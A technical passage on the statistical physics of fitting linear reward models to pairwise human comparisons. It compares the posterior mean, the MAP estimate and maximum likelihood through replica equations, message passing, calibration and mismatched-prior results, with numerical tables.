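Fisher information measures how strongly the probabilities of the outcomes respond to a small change in η. Formally, let P(y | η, s) be the average of P(y | η + √s·u) over u. Then

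J(s) = −E[∂²/∂η² log P(y | η, s)],

where the expectation is over y and over η, which is Gaussian with mean zero and variance γτ² − s.

The equations can be solved by iteration, starting from q = τ², the error with no comparisons. Each step computes v from the second equation and puts it into the first to get a smaller q, until q stops changing.

For the Bradley–Terry model with a Gaussian prior and γ = τ² = 1, the first equation becomes q = 1/(1 + αJ(q)). Numerical integration shows that J increases steadily from 0.171, when the learner knows nothing about the weights, to 0.207, when the learner knows them exactly. These limits on J imply that the posterior mean leaves between 71 and 75 percent of the variance of the weights unexplained at α = 2, and between 33 and 37 percent at α = 10. It ranks about 67 to 68 percent of new pairs correctly at α = 2, and about 80 percent at α = 10. These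 errors are large because a binary choice at this noise level contains little information.

### Why the Bayesian case needs only two quantities

In general, replica symmetry leaves three unknown inner products: a copy with itself, with another copy, and with the true weights. Each has an auxiliary variable, so there are six equations, as Aubin and colleagues show. At T = 1, with the correct prior and noise model, the Nishimori identity reduces the six to two.

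The identity follows from the definition of a posterior. Given the comparisons, the true weights and a random draw from the posterior both follow the posterior distribution, so together they have the same joint distribution as two independent draws. The inner product between a draw and the true weights therefore equals the inner product between two draws. The average squared length of a draw also equals that of the true weights, which the prior fixes at τ² per weight. This leaves only one unknown inner product and its auxiliary variable.

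Let V be the expected squared error of the posterior mean. By the Nishimori identity, a single random draw from the posterior differs from the truth as much, on average, as two draws differ from each other, so its expected squared error is exactly 2V. The average of k independent draws has an expected squared error of V(1 + 1/k), so ten draws come within 10 percent of the best possible error. The identity also implies that the squared overlap between the posterior mean and the true weights is 1 − q/τ², which links squared error to ranking accuracy.

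The identity also implies that the posterior variance equals the actual squared error on average, so the learner's confidence is calibrated. The identity fails at T = 0, because a distribution concentrated on the mode is not the posterior, and it fails when the prior or the noise model is wrong.

### What replaces the two equations for the mode

As T goes to zero, minimisations replace the averages in the one-dimensional problems. The central object is the proximal map. For a function f and a scale λ, it is

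prox_λ[f](h) = the value of a that minimises f(a) + (a − h)²/(2λ).

The map moves h toward the minimum of f, with a penalty that grows with the distance moved. With the squared penalty of a Gaussian prior, it multiplies h by τ²/(τ² + λ). With the absolute-value penalty |a|/b of a Laplace prior, it moves h toward zero by λ/b, or to exactly zero if h is already within λ/b of zero. The minimum value reached in the minimisation, as a function of h, is the Moreau envelope, M_λ[f](h), a smoothed version of f that lies on or below f.

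Advani and Ganguli write out the full equations for numerical measurements y = w·x + ε. Let ℓ be the loss applied to y − w·x and g the penalty, set γ = 1, and write primes for derivatives. Then

q = E[(prox_c[g](w₀ + √v·u) − w₀)²]

v = E[M_a[ℓ]′(ε + √q·u)²] / (α E[M_a[ℓ]″(ε + √q·u)]²)

a/c = E[prox_c[g]′(w₀ + √v·u)]

1 − a/(αc) = E[prox_a[ℓ]′(ε + √q·u)]

The first two equations play the same roles as the Bayesian pair, except that a proximal map replaces the one-dimensional posterior mean in the first. The other two determine the scales a and c. We can think of c as the noise variance that the fitting procedure implicitly assumes when it shrinks a weight, while v is the actual noise variance. The Nishimori identity makes these two variances equal for the posterior mean, but they generally differ for the MAP estimate, so it shrinks weights by the wrong amount. Its v can also be higher.

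With a Gaussian prior, the proximal map multiplies every noisy weight by the same factor. This changes the length of the estimated weight vector but not its direction, so errors in the amount of shrinkage do not affect rankings. The overlap is τ/√(τ² + v) regardless of the factor. A MAP estimate can therefore have a noticeably higher squared error than the posterior mean and still rank answers almost as well, if its v is nearly as low.

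### A case that can be solved by hand

The equations become simple when people give numerical ratings of reward differences, and both the weights and the rating errors are Gaussian. Take γ = τ² = 1 and a noise variance of 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1. The learner's prediction of a rating has error variance 1 + q, which makes J = 1/(1 + q). The two equations are then

v = (1 + q)/α and q = v/(1 + v).

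With α = 2 and a starting value of q = 1, the first round gives v = 1 and q = 0.5. The next rounds give q = 0.429, 0.417 and 0.415, and the values converge to 0.414. Eliminating v gives q² + αq − 1 = 0, so the exact solution is q = (√(α² + 4) − α)/2.

Advani and Ganguli also give the error of an unpenalised least-squares fit, which is 1/(α − 1) at this signal-to-noise ratio. The ranking columns below follow from the angle between the estimated and true weights.

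| Ratings per parameter (α) | Unexplained fraction, posterior mean | Unexplained fraction, unpenalised fit | New pairs ranked correctly, posterior mean | New pairs ranked correctly, unpenalised fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | infinite | 71% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.414 | 1.0 | 78% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.111 | 90% | 90% |

At α = 2, the unpenalised fit is no more accurate in squared error than setting every weight to zero, but it still ranks 75 percent of pairs correctly. Halving every weight would remove half of its squared error without changing the ranking. So a large reduction in squared error may improve the ranking only slightly.

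In this example the MAP estimate equals the posterior mean at every α, because Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior give a Gaussian posterior, whose mean is also its mode. The whole benefit in the table therefore comes from using the prior, and a correctly chosen squared penalty provides the same benefit as averaging over the posterior.

The agreement depends on knowing the noise variance. Mozeika and colleagues also treat the case in which the learner has to estimate it. With a flat prior on the weights, the joint mode's estimate of the noise variance is 1 − 1/α times the true value, because the fitted weights fit some of the noise. At α = 2, the estimate would be half the true value. Averaging over the posterior removes this bias. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, such an error would also affect the weights, since the right amount of shrinkage depends on the noise variance.

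Advani and Ganguli also use the Gaussian example to check the replica method. The posterior mean has an explicit formula here, so they can compute its error from the eigenvalues of a large random matrix, whose distribution has been known since the 1960s. The result agrees with the replica calculation. As more careful rating reduces the noise toward zero, the unexplained fraction approaches 1 − α when α is below 1, because n ratings give no information about d − n of the directions in weight space. When α is above 1, it approaches zero. More careful rating therefore can't make up for having fewer ratings than parameters, unless the prior has some structure that a Gaussian lacks.

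At a given signal-to-noise ratio, an optimal method also has its largest error when the weights and noise are Gaussian. The best squared penalty has the same error whatever the shapes of the two distributions, but when they are not Gaussian, the posterior mean can use their shapes to get a lower error. Non-Gaussian priors and noise models are therefore the natural cases in which to look for a gap between the posterior mean and mode.

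### Why the gap closes as comparisons accumulate

As α increases, v falls roughly in proportion to 1/α. With so little noise, the observation of a weight almost determines its value even without the prior, and over the narrow range of values that remain plausible, the logarithm of a smooth prior is nearly a straight line. The one-dimensional posterior is then nearly Gaussian, so its mean and mode nearly coincide. The uncertainty in each reward difference, γq, shrinks at the same rate, and the same argument applies to the noise model.

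Both estimates then have an error close to 1/(αγJ(0)), the classical limit for large samples. In the Bradley–Terry example with γτ² = 1, this limit is 4.8/α, or about 0.05 at α = 100. The difference between the two estimates shrinks faster than the error. The argument holds only if choices are noisy, because J(0) is infinite if people never choose the worse answer.

### An algorithm that computes the posterior mean

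The two Bayesian equations also describe the progress of an algorithm called approximate message passing. It repeats four operations:

- Predict the reward difference in every comparison from the current weights, with a correction for the influence of the previous round.
- Measure how strongly each choice contradicts its prediction, using the noise model averaged over the remaining uncertainty.
- Combine these discrepancies into a noisy estimate h of each weight.
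- Replace each h by its one-dimensional posterior mean, E[w₀ | w₀ + √v·u = h].

The correction in the first operation stops each comparison from influencing its own next prediction through the weights. This keeps the errors Gaussian instead of letting them take on a more complicated shape, so their variance describes them completely. The two equations predict that variance in each round, a property known as state evolution. The computation per round is proportional to n × d, as it is for a step of gradient descent on the full dataset.

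Message passing does not always reach the lowest possible error. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) studies an example in which every weight is +1 or −1 and the labels have no noise. The comparisons determine the weights almost exactly once α exceeds about 1.249, but message passing finds them only above about 1.493. Between these values, the two equations have more than one solution, and the algorithm stops at a worse one. *Degree-o(n) optimality of Approximate Message Passing* (2026) illustrates the same effect in the problem of recovering a hidden vector from a noisy matrix. The solutions there are low points of a curve, and the algorithm moves downhill from its starting point to the first one it reaches. Aubin and colleagues note that, for Gaussian weights and noiseless binary labels, there is no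 such gap between message passing and the lowest possible error.

### A loss whose minimiser is the posterior mean

Another version of message passing minimises a penalised loss. It differs only in the functions used in the second and fourth operations, a Moreau envelope in one and a proximal map in the other. Advani and Ganguli asked which loss and penalty would make the two versions identical.

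Take the penalty. Let p(h, v) be the prior after blurring with Gaussian noise of variance v, which is the distribution of w₀ + √v·u. The one-dimensional posterior mean satisfies

E[w₀ | h] = h + v · ∂/∂h log p(h, v),

and the proximal map of any convex penalty g satisfies

prox_v[g](h) = h − v · M_v[g]′(h).

The right-hand sides agree for every h if M_v[g](h) equals −log p(h, v), up to a constant. The same comparison for the second operation requires the Moreau envelope of the loss to equal −log P(y | η, s), the negative logarithm of the blurred noise model, with s = γq. When the prior and the noise model are both log-concave, we can invert the envelopes and obtain

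penalty(w) = −M_v[log p(·, v)](w)

loss(y, z) = −M_s[log P(y | ·, s)](z).

The values of q and v come from solving the two Bayesian equations. Minimising this loss plus this penalty then gives the posterior mean in the limit of assumption 5. This replaces the high-dimensional integral with a convex minimisation of the same size as the one for the MAP estimate, so under these assumptions the difficulty of computing the posterior mean is no reason to prefer the mode.

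When the prior is Gaussian, the blurred prior has variance τ² + v, and inverting the envelope gives the penalty w²/(2τ²), the same as in MAP. Gaussian noise also leaves the squared loss unchanged, so the mean and mode agree in the rating example. With a Gaussian prior and Bradley–Terry choices, the posterior mean and mode of a reward model therefore differ only because of the loss on comparisons.

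That difference is small. The table compares the slopes of the two losses, where the slope is how strongly one comparison pushes the estimated rewards apart. It uses γτ² = 1 and s = 1, the largest possible amount of smoothing, which applies when α is close to zero.

| Estimated lead of the chosen answer | Slope of the Bradley–Terry loss | Slope of the smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2.14 | 0.894 | 0.863 |
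| 0.41 | 0.398 | 0.413 |
| 3.06 | 0.045 | 0.064 |

The smoothed loss has a slightly smaller gradient on choices that the weights predict badly and a larger one on those they already predict well. The posterior mean therefore tends to have larger rewards than the MAP estimate, as it did after three wins. As α increases, s shrinks and the smoothed loss approaches the ordinary one.

The difference is larger with a Laplace prior, because blurring rounds off the sharp corner of the absolute-value penalty at zero. When α is very small, v is so large that the blurred prior is nearly Gaussian whatever its original shape, and the best penalty is close to a squared one. Advani and Ganguli point out that this is convenient, because the simplest penalty works best on the statistically hardest problems.

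Computing the smoothed loss requires knowing the prior and the noise model, just as computing the posterior does. Someone who doesn't know them could tune s and v on held-out comparisons, as Advani and Ganguli suggest. This would be a form of regularization that tunes the shape of the loss as well as the strength of the penalty.

### Proofs and simulations

Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula for the Bayesian case without using replicas. Their proof gradually changes the original problem, with its d interacting weights, into the two separate one-dimensional problems, and shows that the average of log Z at the two ends agrees with the formula. The proof requires the Nishimori identity, and they stress that the result does not hold without the correct prior and noise model.

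The theorem relaxes assumption 3 by allowing feature differences that aren't Gaussian, as long as their entries are independent with mean zero, equal variance and bounded third moments. The theorem also allows discrete labels, so it applies to Bradley–Terry choices. Most ordinary priors meet its conditions. It gives the optimal error for almost every α, with possible exceptions at isolated values where the error jumps.

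*Strong replica symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference* (Barbier and Panchenko, 2020) also proves replica symmetry in the Bayesian case. It shows that the overlaps between posterior draws settle to fixed values in a wide class of problems when the learner knows the true model. In the proof, the learner receives a tiny amount of extra information about the weights, too little to change log Z per weight in the limit.

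For penalised fits, Aubin and colleagues proved the formulas for any convex loss with a squared penalty. Their proof uses an inequality for Gaussian random variables to reduce the high-dimensional minimisation to one over a few numbers, and the resulting equations match the replica equations exactly. Their predictions also agreed closely with simulated fits at d = 1,000, averaged over 20 datasets, with error bars that were barely visible. Assumption 5 is therefore harmless for reward models with a thousand or more features.

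For other convex penalties, including the absolute-value penalty of a Laplace prior, Aubin and colleagues give the six replica equations without a full proof. They refer to *The impact of regularization on high-dimensional logistic regression* (Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2019), which uses similar techniques to derive the error of logistic regression with such penalties rigorously. Advani and Ganguli derived the smoothed loss heuristically, assuming that both versions of message passing find the correct answer. They supported it with simulations of logistic choices and Laplace weights, and Aubin and colleagues later sketched a proof that such a loss reaches the Bayes-optimal ranking error.

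The assumption that features are independent is harder to justify than the assumption that d is large. The features of a real network are correlated, and a change of coordinates that removes the correlations generally makes the weights correlated or unequal in variance under the prior. Theorists have partly extended the calculation beyond independent features. Aubin and colleagues say their proof can handle correlated Gaussian features, and *Optimal Estimation in Orthogonally Invariant Generalized Linear Models* (2026) shows that the fixed points of a suitable message-passing algorithm match the replica equations for feature matrices whose distribution is unchanged by rotations.

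For a linear reward with Bradley–Terry choices and independent Gaussian features, the equations for the error of both the posterior mean and the posterior mode now have proofs, whether the prior is Gaussian or Laplace. Solving these equations numerically gives the size of the gap between the two errors.

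## How large the gap is when the assumptions hold

The posterior mean's advantage depends on the method it is compared with. An unpenalised maximum likelihood fit can have an infinite squared error. A MAP estimate with the correct prior has an error about 3 percent higher than the posterior mean's in one example below, and about 20 percent higher in another with a differently shaped prior. Theorists have found cases where a squared penalty of well-chosen strength brings the share of wrong predictions within about 0.00001 of the lowest possible.

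Most of these results come from work on classification. They also apply to comparisons because a Bradley–Terry fit is a logistic regression on feature differences.

### When maximum likelihood has no finite answer

The maximum likelihood fit diverges whenever some weight vector ranks every training pair the way people did. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved how many comparisons it takes to avoid this. With Gaussian features and many parameters, a finite fit almost certainly exists if α is above a threshold, and almost certainly does not exist below it. The threshold satisfies

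1/α_min = min over t of E[max(0, Z − tV)²],

where Z is a standard normal variable and V is the true lead of the chosen answer, measured in standard deviations of the reward differences. V is negative when the person chose the worse answer.

If choices are pure coin tosses, V is also a standard normal variable. The expectation is then (1 + t²)/2, which is smallest at t = 0, so the threshold is 2. Solving the formula numerically for more careful annotators gives higher thresholds:

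| Variance of true reward differences (γτ²) | How often people choose the better answer | Comparisons per parameter needed for a finite fit |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 67% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 79% | 3.1 |
| infinite | 100% | no number is enough |

More reliable annotators therefore make the problem worse. Their choices contradict each other less, so some set of weights is more likely to fit them all. If people never choose the worse answer, the true weights fit every comparison, and the likelihood keeps rising as those weights are scaled up.

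With n comparisons, a finite fit goes from nearly certain to nearly impossible over a narrow range of d/n, about 1/√n wide. Candès and Sur checked the formula on simulated datasets of 4,000 observations, with 50 datasets for each combination of settings, and the observed boundary followed the predicted curve closely.

Correlation between features doesn't change the threshold at a given γτ². A change of coordinates can remove the correlations, and any weights that fit all the choices in one coordinate system correspond to weights that fit them all in the other. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other models of binary choice and to features with elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian.

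### Inflated weights above the threshold

A finite fit can still be very inaccurate. Statisticians often treat five or ten observations per parameter as enough for logistic regression. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, tested this with 4,000 observations and 800 parameters, so α = 5, and with γτ² = 5. The fitted weights scattered around 1.499 times the true weights, as their theory predicted. For weights whose true value was zero, the fitted values had a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with the classical prediction of 2.66.

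The true weights have a root mean square of 5 in the simulation's units. As a fraction of their variance, the squared error is 0.499² from the inflation plus (4.744/5)² from the scatter, which comes to 1.15. Setting every weight to zero would give an error of 1, so by this measure the fit is worse than having no data.

With ten comparisons per parameter (α = 10), the inflation factor falls to 1.168 and the error of maximum likelihood falls to 0.25. Solving the Bayesian equations of the previous section for the same noise level gives an error of 0.14 for the posterior mean, which is the lowest possible, so the error of maximum likelihood is still almost twice the minimum.

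The theory describes infinitely large problems, but it is also accurate for small ones. With 200 parameters and α = 10, the average inflation over 68,000 simulated fits was 1.170, against a predicted 1.168. Sur and Candès also replaced the Gaussian features with ones that, before standardising, took only the values 0, 1 and 2, as in genetic data. The predicted factor of 1.499 still matched the fitted weights.

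### Direction and length

Most of the error of maximum likelihood at α = 5 is in the length of the weight vector, and length does not affect rankings. The next table separates error in length from error in direction for α = 5 and γτ² = 5. The true weights have a Gaussian prior, which the MAP estimate uses. The row for maximum likelihood follows from the figures of Sur and Candès, and the other two rows are numerical solutions of the equations in the previous section. Multiplying every weight by the best factor minimises the squared error.

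| Estimate | Unexplained fraction | Best factor | Unexplained fraction after rescaling | New pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.286 | 82.0% |
| MAP estimate | 0.266 | 1.12 | 0.257 | 83.1% |
| Posterior mean | 0.257 | 1 | 0.257 | 83.1% |

Multiplying the maximum likelihood weights by 0.48 removes three quarters of their squared error without changing the ranking of any pair. The remaining error is in the weights' direction, and it lowers ranking accuracy by about one percentage point compared with the posterior mean. At α = 10, the difference is only about 0.2 points.

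The MAP estimate has almost exactly the same direction as the posterior mean. Its squared error is about 3 percent higher because its weight vector is about 11 percent too short. With noisier choices, this difference nearly disappears. At γτ² = 1 and α = 2, both estimates leave about 74 percent of the variance unexplained.

For a linear reward with a Gaussian prior and a correct Bradley–Terry model, someone who uses the reward only to rank answers, as in best-of-n sampling, gains essentially nothing by replacing the posterior mode with the posterior mean.

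### What an error of length does to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning does depend on the length, because the objective weighs the reward against the KL penalty. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective for an estimated reward r̂ is

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · exp(r̂(answer)/β).

Only the ratio r̂/β appears in this formula, so multiplying every reward by k has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient β by k. The maximum likelihood fit at α = 5 is 1/0.48 ≈ 2.1 times as long as it should be, so a developer who sets β = 0.1 gets the policy that the correctly scaled reward would give with β = 0.048. The MAP estimate is slightly too short, which has the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.112.

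How much this matters depends on how sensitive the objective is to k. Suppose the correctly scaled rewards of the reference model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance S. Training on k times this reward raises the average true reward by kS/β and produces a KL divergence of k²S/(2β²). The expected gain in the objective is therefore

(S/β) · (k − k²/2).

The gain is greatest at k = 1, falls to zero at k = 2 and is negative beyond that. At k = 2.1, training makes the language model slightly worse by the developer's own objective. At α = 10, maximum likelihood gives k = 1.36 and achieves 87 percent of the gain at k = 1. The MAP estimate at α = 5 achieves 99 percent of it.

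A developer can easily correct an error in the reward's length by trying several values of the training coefficient and keeping the one whose policy people like best. After this correction, the maximum likelihood reward at α = 5 gives about 96 percent of the gain that the posterior mean gives. An error in length is therefore a serious problem mainly for someone who takes the reward's scale literally, for example by reusing a value of β that worked with a different reward model.

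### MAP with the true prior when the weights are not Gaussian

The MAP estimate can do much worse than the posterior mean with a Laplace prior. Advani and Ganguli simulated binary choices from a logistic model, which is the Bradley–Terry likelihood with a linear reward, and drew the true weights from a Laplace distribution with density ½exp(−|w|). The features were independent and Gaussian. They kept the number of measurements times the number of weights near 250², so α = 1 means about 250 of each and α = 4 means about 500 measurements and 125 weights. They compared the MAP estimate under the correct Laplace prior with the estimate from the smoothed loss and penalty, which should reproduce the posterior mean.

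The smoothed version's squared error was substantially lower, especially at low α, and matched the theoretical error of the posterior mean. Both methods used the true prior and the true noise model, so this gap comes entirely from using the mode.

The absolute-value penalty explains why the gap is large when data are scarce. Suppose all the weights start at zero. Each comparison pushes a weight by half the corresponding feature difference, and the pushes from n comparisons add up to a random total with a standard deviation of about ½√(αγ). With α = γ = 1 this is 0.5, plus a small contribution from the true weight. The penalty opposes this total with a strength of 1, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless its total push exceeds 1 in magnitude. More than nine in ten weights therefore stay at zero, although none of the true weights is zero.

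In an approximate solution of the equations for this case, the MAP estimate leaves over 90 percent of the variance unexplained, while the posterior mean leaves less than 80 percent. The direction of the MAP estimate is also less accurate, because the penalty treats large and small weights differently. MAP ranks about 59 percent of new pairs correctly and the posterior mean about 66 percent, so the choice between them would affect which answers a developer selects.

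However, a squared penalty would avoid most of this loss. As with numerical ratings, its error depends on the variance of the true weights, not on the shape of their distribution. At α = γ = 1, the fit also leaves just under 80 percent of the variance unexplained. In this example, the incorrect Gaussian prior gives a much better mode than the correct Laplace prior.

### The 20 percent saving in data

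The same pattern appears in the most quotable result in this literature. Advani and Ganguli report that optimal inference can need up to 20 percent less data than MAP for the same accuracy. The figure comes from a problem with numerical measurements, in which both the weights and the measurement errors have Laplace distributions with equal variance. To bring the unexplained fraction down to 0.4, the three methods need the following amounts of data:

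| Method | Measurements per parameter |
|---|---|
| Posterior mean, computed with the smoothed loss and penalty | about 1.7 |
| Squared loss with the best squared penalty | about 2.1 |
| MAP with the true prior and noise model | about 2.2 |

The squared fit needs slightly less data than MAP, even though it ignores the shapes of both distributions. The saving of about 20 percent is therefore nearly the same whether measured against MAP or a well-tuned squared fit. Simulations with 20 trials per setting agreed with the predicted curves.

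Part of this advantage comes from the measurement errors, so the result is not a reason to expect a 20 percent saving from human comparisons. Laplace errors are mostly small with occasional large ones, and a method that accounts for this can discount the large ones. A binary choice doesn't show how large an error is, and for Bradley–Terry choices the optimal loss is already close to the ordinary one. Any large saving would have to come from the shape of the prior.

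The shape of the prior can matter more than it does for the Laplace distribution. In the previous section's example, where every weight is +1 or −1 and labels have no noise, the posterior mean recovers the weights almost exactly at α = 1.5. A fit with a squared penalty does no better than it would with Gaussian weights, because it doesn't use the restriction to two values. If many true weights are exactly zero, the prior is usually not log-concave, and the smoothed loss and penalty are no longer guaranteed to match the posterior mean. Advani and Ganguli describe the size of the remaining gap for such sparse weights as an open question.

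### Tuned regularization

The strongest alternative to the posterior mean is a penalised fit whose penalty is chosen for its performance on new data. Aubin and colleagues studied such fits with Gaussian weights and labels given by the sign of w·x, which corresponds to people who always choose the better answer. For each α, they set the strength of a squared penalty to minimise the share of wrong predictions. Logistic regression with that penalty had an error only about 0.00001 above the Bayes-optimal error.

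The optimal penalty shrinks toward zero as α grows. With no penalty at all, the fit has no finite solution, but its direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, the weight vector that leaves the largest gap between the two classes. Aubin and colleagues also derived the errors for large α:

| Method | Share of new pairs ranked wrongly, for large α | At α = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.4417/α | 0.44% |
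| Maximum margin | 0.500/α | 0.50% |
| Squared loss on the labels, with the best penalty | 0.2405/√α | 2.4% |

The maximum-margin solution needs about 13 percent more comparisons than the optimal method to reach the same accuracy. A squared loss does far worse, even with a tuned penalty, because it treats the labels as numbers to reproduce and so penalises correct predictions for being too confident.

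These rates apply only when the labels have no noise. A noiseless comparison establishes which side of a boundary the true weights lie on, so errors fall in proportion to 1/α. Noisy choices have to be averaged, so the ranking error falls only in proportion to 1/√α. With γτ² = 1, the posterior mean still ranks about 7 percent of new pairs wrongly at α = 100, about 16 times the noiseless figure. The noiseless rates would therefore underestimate how many human comparisons a reward model needs.

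Tuned regularization still nearly matches the optimum when the labels are noisy. Verchand and Montanari (2024), in *High-dimensional logistic regression with missing data*, analysed noisy logistic labels when some feature entries are missing and the learner replaces them with their average, zero. With about 70 percent of the entries observed, they calculated the test error over a range of noise levels and sample sizes. Logistic regression with the best squared penalty again came within about 0.00001 of the optimum. This optimum is a conjecture based on the replica method, because existing proofs do not cover missing entries. The test errors of simulated fits with 600 features, averaged over 150 trials, nearly matched both the calculated error and the conjectured optimum.

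Verchand and Montanari also show how much this performance depends on the penalty. Even at around ten observations per parameter, an unpenalised fit to the completed data was overconfident and clearly worse than the optimum. Filling the gaps with random draws from the known distribution of the features was worse than filling them with zeros at every penalty strength they tried.

This near-tie makes sense when the prior is Gaussian, because the optimal loss and penalty are then close to those of ordinary penalised logistic regression. Only the strength of the penalty has to be tuned, and held-out comparisons are good for tuning a single number. Advani and Ganguli report large gaps with Laplace weights, squared error, and a MAP penalty fixed by the prior, whereas Aubin and colleagues measure rankings with Gaussian weights and a penalty chosen for that purpose, so the two sets of results do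 not conflict.

### Calibration

A method can rank answers almost optimally and still give badly wrong probabilities. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) calculates the accuracy of both the rankings and the probabilities for a probit model, in which people perceive the reward difference with Gaussian noise and choose the answer that seems better. It proves that the posterior predictive probability is exactly calibrated in the limit of many parameters, so among all pairs assigned a probability of 0.8, people choose the first answer 80 percent of the time. It also proves that message passing computes this probability correctly for almost every individual pair.

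With α = 10 and perception noise half as large as the typical reward difference, an almost unpenalised logistic fit predicted 17.4 percent of new choices wrongly, compared with 17.3 percent for the Bayesian prediction. Even someone who knew the true weights would get 14.8 percent wrong, because the choices are noisy. The logistic fit was almost as accurate as the Bayesian prediction, but it was clearly overconfident.

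Their formula for the calibration error shows where the overconfidence comes from. Suppose a fit that is k times too long gives answer A a lead of ω. The true lead is then normally distributed with mean ω/k and some variance s, which reflects the remaining error of direction. If the perception noise has variance ν², people choose A with probability

Φ((ω/k) / √(s + ν²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A fit can therefore be overconfident because its weights are too long (k above 1) or because it ignores the remaining uncertainty s. Correcting the length deals only with the first problem.

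The same reasoning applies to the Bradley–Terry example with α = 5 and γτ² = 5. Take all the pairs for which σ(w·x), computed from a given estimate, equals 90 percent. Averaging σ over the uncertainty in the true lead gives the actual frequency with which people choose the favoured answer:

| Weights put into σ | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 90% | 69% |
| MAP estimate | 90% | 88% |
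| Posterior mean | 90% | 86% |

The MAP estimate is better calibrated here than the posterior mean because its weight vector is slightly too short, which partly makes up for ignoring the uncertainty. Only the posterior predictive probability would be 90 percent for pairs where the actual frequency is 90 percent.

Tuning the penalty also improves calibration, but the result depends on the criterion. Clarté and colleagues compared the penalty that minimises the share of wrong predictions with the one that minimises the log loss on held-out data. The two gave almost the same accuracy. In most settings, the fit tuned on log loss was much less overconfident than the fit tuned on wrong predictions, and at small α it was slightly underconfident. The order reversed when both α and the noise were large. The log loss is usually the better criterion for someone who needs probabilities, because a wrong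 length raises the log loss but doesn't change the number of ranking errors.

However, calibration is only an average property. Pairs with the same predicted probability still have different Bayesian probabilities, and Clarté and colleagues found that these differed more under the penalty tuned on log loss. Better calibration therefore did not mean a more accurate probability for each pair.

The trade-off between accuracy and calibration may be sharper in larger models. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, studied the random features model, a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer and a trained last layer. With the penalty tuned for the best performance, calibration followed a curve resembling double descent as they added parameters. In double descent, a model's error rises and then falls again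 as the model grows. An empirical Bayes method, which estimates the settings of the prior from the data, was well calibrated even with far more parameters than examples, but it made more classification errors than the tuned fit.

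## What theory says when the prior or the noise model is wrong

The guarantees for the posterior mean assume that the learner knows both the prior and the noise model, but nobody who fits a reward model to human comparisons knows either exactly. A wrong prior matters mostly when comparisons are scarce, and the learner can correct much of it from the data, whereas a wrong noise model can cause an error that remains no matter how many comparisons the learner collects.

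### What a wrong prior breaks

The posterior mean always minimises the squared error averaged over the posterior the learner computed. This property is useful only if the true weights behave like a draw from that posterior. If the prior is wrong, they don't, so another estimate may have a lower actual error.

For the same reason, the Nishimori identity typically fails, as *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) notes. Without it, the two equations of the Bayes-optimal case are not enough, and the posterior variance can differ from the actual squared error.

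Replica symmetry also fails in some problems. *Estimating rank-one matrices with mismatched prior and noise* (2023) describes this failure for the problem of recovering a hidden vector from a noisy matrix. It should not happen for a linear reward with Bradley–Terry choices and a Gaussian prior. That posterior is log-concave even if the prior has the wrong width, and log-concavity keeps the overlaps close to fixed values.

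### A prior of the wrong width

In *Performance of Bayesian linear regression in a model with mismatch* (2021), Barbier, Chen and colleagues calculated the error of the posterior mean when the true noise is Gaussian and the learner uses a Gaussian prior of any width and any log-concave noise model. Their result involves four coupled equations, compared with two in the Bayes-optimal case. The equations have an explicit solution if the learner also assumes Gaussian noise. The table shows values from this solution for numerical ratings with α = 2, where the true weights and the rating noise both have variance 1 and the learner knows the noise variance.

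| Assumed standard deviation of the weights (true value 1) | Actual squared error per weight | Posterior variance per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| infinite | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At this sample size and noise level, a prior that is too wide by some factor increases the error as much as one that is too narrow by the same factor, but only the narrow prior makes the learner overconfident. When the prior is twice as wide as it should be, the posterior variance is somewhat larger than the actual error. When it is half as wide as it should be, the posterior variance is about a third of the actual error, and when it is a tenth as wide, about a hundredth.

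Held-out ratings can be used to find the best width, because the expected squared error on a new rating is the noise variance plus the error in the table. A point estimate tuned this way can beat a posterior mean with a bad prior. The tuned penalised fit has an error of 0.41, compared with about 1.0 for a posterior mean whose prior is far too wide.

The mean and mode coincide in this example, so it supports tuning the prior's width but not choosing the mode over the mean. A posterior mean with the tuned width would also reach 0.41. A prior that is too wide does much less harm to rankings than to squared error, as the earlier results for the unpenalised fit showed.

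### A prior of the wrong shape

Barbier and colleagues also found that, with a Gaussian prior, the error depends on the true weights only through their average square. This is because independent Gaussian features and a Gaussian prior both look the same from every direction, so the expected error can depend on the length of the true weight vector but not on its direction. The same argument applies to Bradley–Terry choices.

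Sáenz and Sur (2026), in *Characterizing Finite-Dimensional Posterior Marginals in High-Dimensional GLMs via Leave-One-Out*, extended the theory of wrong priors to logistic regression, and so to linear rewards with Bradley–Terry choices. They assume independent Gaussian features and a smooth, strongly log-concave prior p. When n and d grow at a fixed ratio, the posterior density of a single weight b approaches a multiple of

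p(b) · exp(−(b − m)²/(2v)), with m = k·w₀ + s·u.

Here w₀ is the true weight and u is a standard normal variable. The constants k, s and v come from a set of coupled equations. With the correct prior and noise model, k = 1 and s² = v, so the learner in effect observes the true weight plus Gaussian noise of the variance it assumes. With a wrong prior these equalities can fail. If α stays fixed as n grows, v does not shrink to zero, so the prior p(b) remains in the formula. More data therefore doesn't remove the effect of a bad prior if the number of parameters grows at the same rate.

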